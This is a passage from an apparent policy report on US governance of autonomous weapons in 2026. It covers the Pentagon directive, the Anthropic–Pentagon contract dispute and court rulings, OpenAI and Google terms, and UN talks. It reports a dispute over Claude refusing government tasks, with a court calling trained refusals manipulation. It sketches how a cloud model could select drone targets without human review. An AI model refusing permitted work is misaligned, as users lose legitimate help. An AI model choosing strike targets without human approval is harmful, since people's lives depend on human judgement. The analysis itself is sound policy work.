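| Supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and target only equipment | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and target only equipment | The same gun on a robot boat |
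| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that disables drones |

"Supervised" here means that a human is on the loop. These exemptions waive only the senior review. The ship's gun still needs tests, trained operators and a legal review, and the department's purchasing rules should require somebody to record why the gun is exempt.

The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed drones or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

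The directive also excludes any system that is not a weapon system. If the Maven Smart System counts as decision support, none of these reviews applies to it, however much it contributes to choosing a target. CSIS proposes a wider definition that would narrow this gap by including software that selects and engages targets by itself. The directive's wording may already cover such software, since it describes what a system does rather than what it is made of, but CSIS argues that people still apply it only to the drone or missile. Even the wider definition would not cover Maven as officials describe it, because people approve the targets, but it would cover a later version that sent targets to launchers without human approval.

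In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the two reviews. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to tell the public about it.

### A hunting drone and a ship's gun

Suppose the Army wants a drone that hunts rocket launchers. A commander will mark out a square 20 kilometres on each side, and a group of drones will search it for three hours and dive on anything that matches the launcher. An official working through the flow chart would first ask whether an earlier approval covers the drone, or whether it will be used only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Neither applies, because the design is new and no operator will pick out the individual launchers. The drone also uses lethal force and does not defend a base or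 a vehicle, so it needs both reviews.

At the first review, the three officials would judge plans. They would have to verify that a commander can limit the search, that the drone stops attacking when its three hours are up, and that the design accounts for the risk to things that are not targets, such as a crane truck built on the same chassis as the launcher. They would also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. At the second review, they would need evidence from demonstrations. They would have to see that operators understand the drone's limits, that someone will monitor it for new problems, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it starts attacking the wrong things.

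Suppose the tests show that the drone finds every launcher but also mistakes one other truck in 200 for a launcher. In a square with 10 launchers and 400 other trucks, it would make 12 strikes on average, and two of them, or 17%, would hit the wrong truck. In a desert valley with 10 launchers and 40 other trucks, it would hit a wrong truck about once in every five missions. One panel might approve the drone for both places, another only for the desert, and a third for neither. All three could say they had applied the standard of appropriate human judgment, and the directive would not show which of them was mistaken.

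A drone is exempt from the reviews if its only mode requires a pilot to pick out each launcher. If it also has a search mode, it needs the reviews, even if the Army expects to use the piloted mode nearly all the time. An update that adds a search mode to a piloted drone already in service also needs senior approval, because it turns the drone into an autonomous weapon. This rule is sensible for drones on which the human step is only a software setting, but it depends on the people who install the update reporting what it does.

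The second system is a gun on a supply ship. It fires at incoming missiles by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. The gun is exempt because the ship has a crew, the targets are equipment, and an attack leaves only seconds to respond. The directive therefore allows it to fire without anyone approving each shot. The gun would still be exempt if the Navy moved it ashore to protect a barracks. It would lose the exemption if the Navy intended it to fire on soldiers launching drones from a beach, because soldiers are not equipment. Whether a speedboat with a crew counts as equipment is less clear.

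The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so an exempt gun could still hit a friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. But the reasoning is sound, because a ship's crew can predict what the gun will react to far better than a commander can predict what a drone will encounter in 400 square kilometres of countryside.

### Who can tell when the standard is breached?

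Defenders of the flexible standard can point to this difference, because a single rule that left the gun usable would be far too weak for the drone. Under the "appropriate" standard, reviewers can require more human judgment for the drone than for the gun, and they could require a person to approve every target if a particular weapon seemed to need it. The standard also doesn't shift blame to the software. A commander who sends the drones into a valley full of refugees remains responsible for that decision and for ignoring the test results.

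Commanders and reviewers can be accountable only if somebody can tell when they have fallen short. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's standard for human judgement has lacked a clear definition. An outsider could in principle discover that the Pentagon had skipped a review, but could hardly show that a review had approved a weapon with too little human judgement. Human Rights Watch accepted in 2023 that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

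Even a skipped review would be hard to discover. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch, found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review in the seven years since the first directive. At a briefing in January 2023, a defence official would not say whether any had. That October, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials still repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been, or would be, subject to it. The public record doesn't show whether the department held reviews in secret, built only exempt weapons, or used waivers.

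A federal survey offers some indirect evidence of how the Pentagon treats its softer rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps staff learn the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

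Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey also covered non-weapon tools and did not examine the senior reviews. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible-AI strategy, and the reviewers must confirm before fielding that a monitoring arrangement exists. If three officials in ten don't know whether their system will have one, the reviewers have good reason to check carefully.

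Each approval could state the largest area, the longest search and the highest rate of wrong targets that the reviewers had accepted for that weapon. The standard would keep the advantages of flexibility, since the gun and the drone would have different limits, but a commander who exceeded them would plainly be in breach. The directive already requires commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval, so this change would mostly mean writing the limits down.

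### The doctrine and the missing revision

The April 2026 targeting doctrine predicts that AI will initiate actions while people monitor. This does not conflict with Directive 3000.09, which has never required a person to initiate each action. The doctrine reflects a change in how the Pentagon expects targets to be chosen as normal practice, but a new weapon that worked this way would still need approval under the directive unless an exemption or a waiver applied.

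NDTV reported that the prediction is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the revision resulted from several years of work that drew on exercises and wargames. The chapter also acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any. The public cannot read the whole document because the latest version available is from 2018.

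A new directive could have supplied the guidelines. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. It may not have finished the work, or it may have issued the revision without making it public, as it did with the April doctrine. The memorandum requires the secretary to issue a new text but doesn't mention publishing it.

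The memorandum gives only a few hints about what the update should contain. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which an official could take to include two rounds of senior review. It mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. One of its four general policies is titled "accountability", but it covers free speech, surveillance and privacy, not strikes.

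More promisingly, the memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That could strengthen the current rule for the hunting drone, because a commander with no radio link can neither monitor the drone nor correct it. For targeting software, though, it could mean only that somebody watches the results. The memorandum also sets terms for the companies that supply the AI, including a ban on disabling it without the government's approval.

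### A new command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, with the directive's revision overdue, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build robotic and autonomous systems and provide them across the armed forces. He complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The last new command of this rank was Space Command in 2019. CSIS reported that the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group began with $225 million in late 2025, and that roughly $54 billion had already been requested for it for 2027.

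Brandi Vincent (2026) of DefenseScoop obtained a November 30 memo that sets the timetable for the new command, and she describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team creating the command was to send guidance to the armed forces by December 4 and consult Congress on its legal powers by December 31. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command should be able to begin operating by October 1. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry. The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention human judgement.

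That omission may not matter much, since the directive applies to every part of the department. But the directive gives different duties to those who acquire weapons and those who use them. The armed services, the Special Operations Command and the defence agencies have to design, test and submit weapons for review. Other commands mainly have to use the weapons as approved. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it may do both, but the 2023 text does not name it among the organisations that must submit weapons. A revised directive should add it.

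The command also needs a law. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill would create a combatant command for autonomous systems. However, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the final bill as weak in early December. According to the November memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

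### The firmer rule for nuclear weapons

The United States has accepted a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. NSPM-11 has since rescinded the previous administration's AI memorandum and associated guidance, which had also protected the human role in nuclear decisions. But a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute, and nothing in the public text of NSPM-11 permits a machine to launch a nuclear weapon.

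A firm rule is easier to write for nuclear weapons. A president may never have to decide whether to launch them, whereas a commander may approve hundreds of conventional strikes in a day. Submarines can also retaliate after an attack, so waiting for a person is less dangerous than it is for a ship with a missile seconds away. Still, keeping a person in the loop protects against a launch that nobody ordered, but not against an order based on a false warning.

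The 2025 act states a policy but doesn't impose a ban. The Senate committee's bill would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association points out that this bill would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

### What Congress may add

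For conventional weapons, the committee's bill would write the standard of appropriate human judgment and the existing review into law. It would also specify some of what the directive leaves vague. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack, and the weapon would need a fail-safe that gives them manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. A central register would collect failures and near misses, which could help investigators notice when the same software makes the same mistake in several places.

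The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology rather than trying to stop these weapons. It would also give more work to the department's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon was asking to cut by two-thirds.

The effect of the new duties would depend on their qualifiers. A separate Senate bill, S. 4682, has similar provisions but applies them only "to the maximum extent practicable" (govinfo). It requires supervision and a means of intervening "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed to fly without a radio link, and the old difficulty with "appropriate" would return. The bill also calls for manual control when an enemy jams the weapon, although jamming may cut the link that manual control needs. Senator Adam Schiff proposed his own design and safety rules in the *Human Authority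 in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version that month and has not returned to it, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact one before January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress, with the Democratic majorities elected in November, will have to start again. Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, co-wrote the bill on which the committee based most of its text on autonomous weapons.

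## Contracts between AI companies and the Pentagon in 2026

Congress has not yet decided how much human judgement a weapon needs, and the Pentagon's directive leaves the question to reviewers. Some companies that supply the Pentagon with AI have tried to set their own limits by contract. Anthropic, which makes Claude, insisted on a ban and lost its place as a supplier. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google accepted looser terms. A contract can fail to prevent a company's AI from firing weapons if the wording permits that use, or if the company cannot detect or stop a breach.

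### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

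In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He thought these weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer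 to help improve their reliability. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about values. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

The weapons ban was narrow. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital, and his definition of fully autonomous weapons probably excludes a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because its crew can still intervene. The ban also allowed Claude to rank targets for people to approve, as the Washington Post reported it did in the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran. The ban would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, where people approved the target. According to Transformer, Anthropic also entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms.

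### Why the Pentagon would not sign

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the ban would have prevented little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The Pentagon objected to a company setting the rule. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon's suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it.

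Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in one threat and as essential in the other. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two limits (Fortune, 2026), and it let the deadline pass.

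That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

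Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the security case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained this claim by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

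Such a rule would be unworkable in a missile attack, when a crew may have thirty seconds to decide. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei has said that the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about new contract language, "I think we are very close here."

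### The lawsuits

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the law in that case, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system.

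On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, and that Anthropic's motives did not matter. It also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views.

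Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge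 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### What Anthropic could enforce

The two courts also described Anthropic's power over its model differently. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has it. The military version gives each request a risk score, which Anthropic cannot read. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

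Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", which takes place before delivery. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reported. The majority cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. In one case, described in Lin's order, Claude refused a task for staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a commander could still worry if doubt about whether a use was allowed arose during an operation.

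A supplier that trains its model to refuse has a safeguard that works even when it cannot see how customers use the model. The Pentagon could not remove this safeguard by changing a setting, as it could with a software permission. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, and could reject one that refused too much.

A model also has to recognise a forbidden use before it can refuse. A request for Claude to rank forty trucks by military value looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking or a launcher will use it to fire automatically. Training might stop Claude from knowingly steering a drone into a crowd, but it is much less likely to stop Claude from choosing targets for a weapon it hasn't been told about.

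### OpenAI's clause

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on February 27, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The part of the contract that OpenAI published is looser. It lets the Pentagon use the AI "for all lawful purposes", but not "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

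The last condition removes most of the ban. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack. If the drone that hunts rocket launchers passed its senior reviews and no other rule required human control, the clause would let OpenAI's model direct it, although the red line would not. The word "independently" is also open to argument, since the Pentagon could say that a model working alongside other software is not acting independently.

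OpenAI says that a later change in policy would not loosen the limit, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text gives the directive's date in the sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions law and policy without a date. Even if OpenAI is right, holding the contract to the 2023 directive would preserve the directive's permission for autonomous weapons along with its safeguards.

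After critics called their contract vague, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on March 2 that forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. The additions do not mention weapons. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had only raised more questions.

### Whether keeping the model in the cloud prevents autonomous attacks

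OpenAI relies on technical limits as well as the contract to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. It runs the models in data centres and does not put them on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. A drone operating autonomously over a battlefield cannot depend on a data centre, because the enemy may jam the connection.

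This is a good argument about a drone that must choose between unfamiliar objects after losing contact, but a target can also be chosen before the drone takes off. Suppose a model in a data centre receives aerial pictures of a valley with 60 vehicles. It labels ten of them rocket launchers and sends each of ten waiting drones one picture and one set of coordinates. The drones take off automatically and fly for ten minutes without a radio link. A small program on each drone then finds the vehicle in the picture and steers into it.

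In this example, OpenAI's model stays in the cloud and needs a connection only before take-off, but its location doesn't affect how much a person decides. If nobody reviews the ten choices, software has both selected and attacked the targets. If an officer checks each vehicle and approves the launch, the same equipment is a semi-autonomous weapon with terminal guidance.

Anthropic rejected the cloud argument for similar reasons, according to reporting that Transformer collected. Drones like those used in Ukraine often run a small vision program on board and do other processing in the cloud. Armed forces have strong reason to keep them connected to the most powerful models for as long as possible.

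OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which sort requests and answers into permitted and forbidden ones. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. These safeguards give OpenAI a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. But a person familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that a classifier could not confirm whether anyone had reviewed an attack, and that OpenAI could not use one to block something the government considered legal.

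A stronger contract could require the model's target lists to go only to a system that blocks each strike until a named person approves it. OpenAI's cleared staff could then inspect the approval records. The published terms do not require this, but it would address the valley example far better than a rule about where the model runs.

### Google's three positions

After Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". xAI had already signed a classified agreement.

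Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States. The same applies to autonomous weapons, and to selecting targets for them, without "appropriate human oversight and control". This wording fits the model in the valley example better than OpenAI's does, because it mentions target selection, but it is much weaker. The Next Web reads "should not" as advice, much as the lawyer Charlie Bullock did, and the contract does not define "appropriate". The government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings. Google reportedly has no veto over lawful uses, and it cannot see the requests or answers on a classified network cut off from the internet.

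By the day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior researchers at Google DeepMind. They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding such harms only if it rejected all classified work. That would also rule out harmless uses, such as translating documents, but the employees were right that Google could not check what the Pentagon did on classified networks.

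On the day Google confirmed the agreement, Bloomberg reported that Google had quietly left the $100 million drone-swarm contest in February, after advancing in it. The contest was for software that would turn a commander's spoken words into instructions for a swarm. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg reviewed. Google was willing to sell a general model for classified work but not to build a control system for a particular weapon. This limits what Google's own engineers design, but not what the Pentagon can do with Gemini.

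In 2018 Google promised human review and "non-offensive uses only". The 2026 contract no longer rules out offensive uses, and it allows autonomous weapons if the oversight is "appropriate". The Maven software could only label objects in video, whereas Gemini can describe a picture, compare targets or write the code that passes coordinates to a launcher. Only the contract's wording and the Pentagon's own rules determine which of these uses are allowed.

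The table sets the three companies' terms side by side.

| | Anthropic's proposed ban | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weapons it covers | Fully autonomous ones | Autonomous ones, where law or policy requires human control | Autonomous ones without "appropriate" oversight, including target selection |
| Strength of the wording | A ban | A ban with a large exception | "Should not be used for" |
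| Whether the company can see the use | No | Partly, through its cloud software and cleared staff | No |
| What the company can do about misuse | Train the next model to refuse, or object if it learns of a breach | Block requests within limits, or end the contract | Very little |

### The rule against switching a system off

The June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 further limits suppliers by requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes this as a requirement for prior approval.

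The rule has a sound military reason. If targeting software stops working during an attack, a commander may lose track of friendly troops as well as the enemy, and a hacker who broke into a supplier could misuse any off switch the supplier kept. The memorandum therefore covers what a company is able to do, so a promise never to use the switch would not be enough.

By Lin's account, Claude already met this standard once the Pentagon had installed it. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to fit to the standard because OpenAI runs the models and updates the classifiers itself, and a classifier that blocks a request prevents a use of the system. If OpenAI ended the contract over a breach, it would presumably cut off the service too. The government could approve in advance the classifiers and the terms for ending the contract, but it would then have a say in which of its own requests OpenAI may block.

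Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, describes the rule as banning suppliers from "pulling the plug". A company can still refuse to sell, so its influence is greatest before it signs a contract. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

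### Who should set the limit

The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in March 2026, summarises the Pentagon's position that it, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform. One reason for this position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Another is practical. Maven has run models from more than one company, and if each supplier set its own conditions, officers would have to remember during an operation which rules applied to which model.

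Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. He also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one supporting Anthropic, although their companies had signed with the Pentagon.

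Suppliers know a good deal about how their models fail. They see them make mistakes in many kinds of work and may recognise a weakness that a few weeks of military testing would miss. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing its military expertise. But the Pentagon knows far more about battlefields, and it can test a model on real drone video that the supplier has never seen. The supplier's knowledge is a strong reason to listen to its warnings, but does not entitle it to the final decision.

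Elected officials have a better claim than AI companies to decide whether the United States should ever let a machine choose whom to kill. But whether a particular model can tell a rocket launcher from a crane truck is a factual question that holding office does not help anyone answer. The democratic argument is also weaker because the meaning of "all lawful uses" depends largely on policies that the Pentagon writes itself. Congress has passed no law requiring a person to approve each conventional strike, and the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public.

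Relying on suppliers is no safer. Google dropped its principles when competition increased, and OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. One company's refusal may delay a use of AI or make it more expensive, but cannot prevent it as long as another company will sell a similar model.

The government could keep the final decision and still make better use of what suppliers know. Each supplier would list the conditions in which its model is unreliable, and the officials who review a weapon would have to answer those warnings in writing before approving it. If the weapon later failed in a way the supplier had predicted, investigators could see who overruled the warning and why.

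This would work only if suppliers could speak frankly. Henderson wrote in her dissent that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority replied, in effect, that the Pentagon must be able to exclude a product it cannot rely on. It plainly must, but it could buy from another company, as Lin noted, without labeling the first one a threat. A company that fears the label has a reason to keep quiet about what its model gets wrong.

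## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Only an agreement between states could set the same limit on autonomous weapons for everyone, because a contract between an American company and the Pentagon does not bind Russia, Turkey or a drone workshop in Ukraine. Diplomats have been discussing such an agreement in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to develop an international text by 2028, but did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

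### The Convention, the General Assembly and the 2026 deadline

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, its protocols deal with particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a protocol for them. An expert group began work on the subject in 2017. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* stresses that the Convention's 128 parties include all the major military powers.

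The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, told delegates he was asking only whether they could live with a text, not whether they agreed with it. When one state cannot accept a word and another cannot accept its replacement, the easiest solution is often to delete the passage.

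No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. It passed the next a year later by 166 to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, according to Fakti.bg. In 2025 a further resolution won 156 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. In October 2026, 163 states in the same committee called for negotiations on an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

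António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. He and the president of the ICRC repeated the appeal on August 25. In den Bosch had already said in March that states would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

### Which weapons the text would cover

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the characteristics of its targets, so the definition covers a drone sent to hit any tank of a given model.

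The group revised this paragraph in its last session, from August 31 to September 4, 2026. In the new version, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people responsible for the attack have chosen the specific target or a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record that the quoted phrase covers, for example, a particular formation, but not a whole class of objects. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

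Ireland saw a loophole, because the operator's choice can become outdated before the weapon strikes. Another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records several attempts to fix this. One would have required people to determine the "moment of engagement" as well as the target. Turkey objected that this would cover loitering munitions whose operators choose the target but leave the timing to the machine. Singapore pointed out that nobody launching a torpedo at a moving ship knows exactly when it will hit.

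China wanted to cover far fewer weapons and proposed wording that would include only a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its best argument was that a machine built to mark or light up targets might kill somebody in extreme circumstances, and that rules for machines designed to kill should not apply to it. But the same wording would exempt the Harpy, which is built to destroy radars. The maker of a tank-hunting drone could also claim that it was designed to destroy vehicles, even though its attacks would kill the crews. In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons for purposes other than those they were designed for, and gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. The group did not adopt China's test.

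None of these versions is aimed at software that recommends targets to people. Australia said the text was not intended to cover decision-support systems. The rules would therefore not have applied to Maven's part in the strike on the school in Minab, or to the officers who approved names generated by Lavender.

### The draft before and after September

On September 3, In den Bosch presented a revised draft that many delegations said they could accept. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia called it a step in the right direction and the United States praised its overall balance. The group adopted a considerably weaker text early on September 5.

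The Washington Post later reported how this had happened, citing three unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. According to Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의*, a Korean summary of the article, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours revising the text in closed session, without cameras or civil-society observers. Each side had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and the smaller teams struggled to keep up with the edits. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the Post's questions.

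The public record supports much of this account. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text and lists several of the same deletions. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

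The table compares the December draft with the September outcome, as Human Rights Watch and the delegates described it. It also includes changes made between the two, some of which appear in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).
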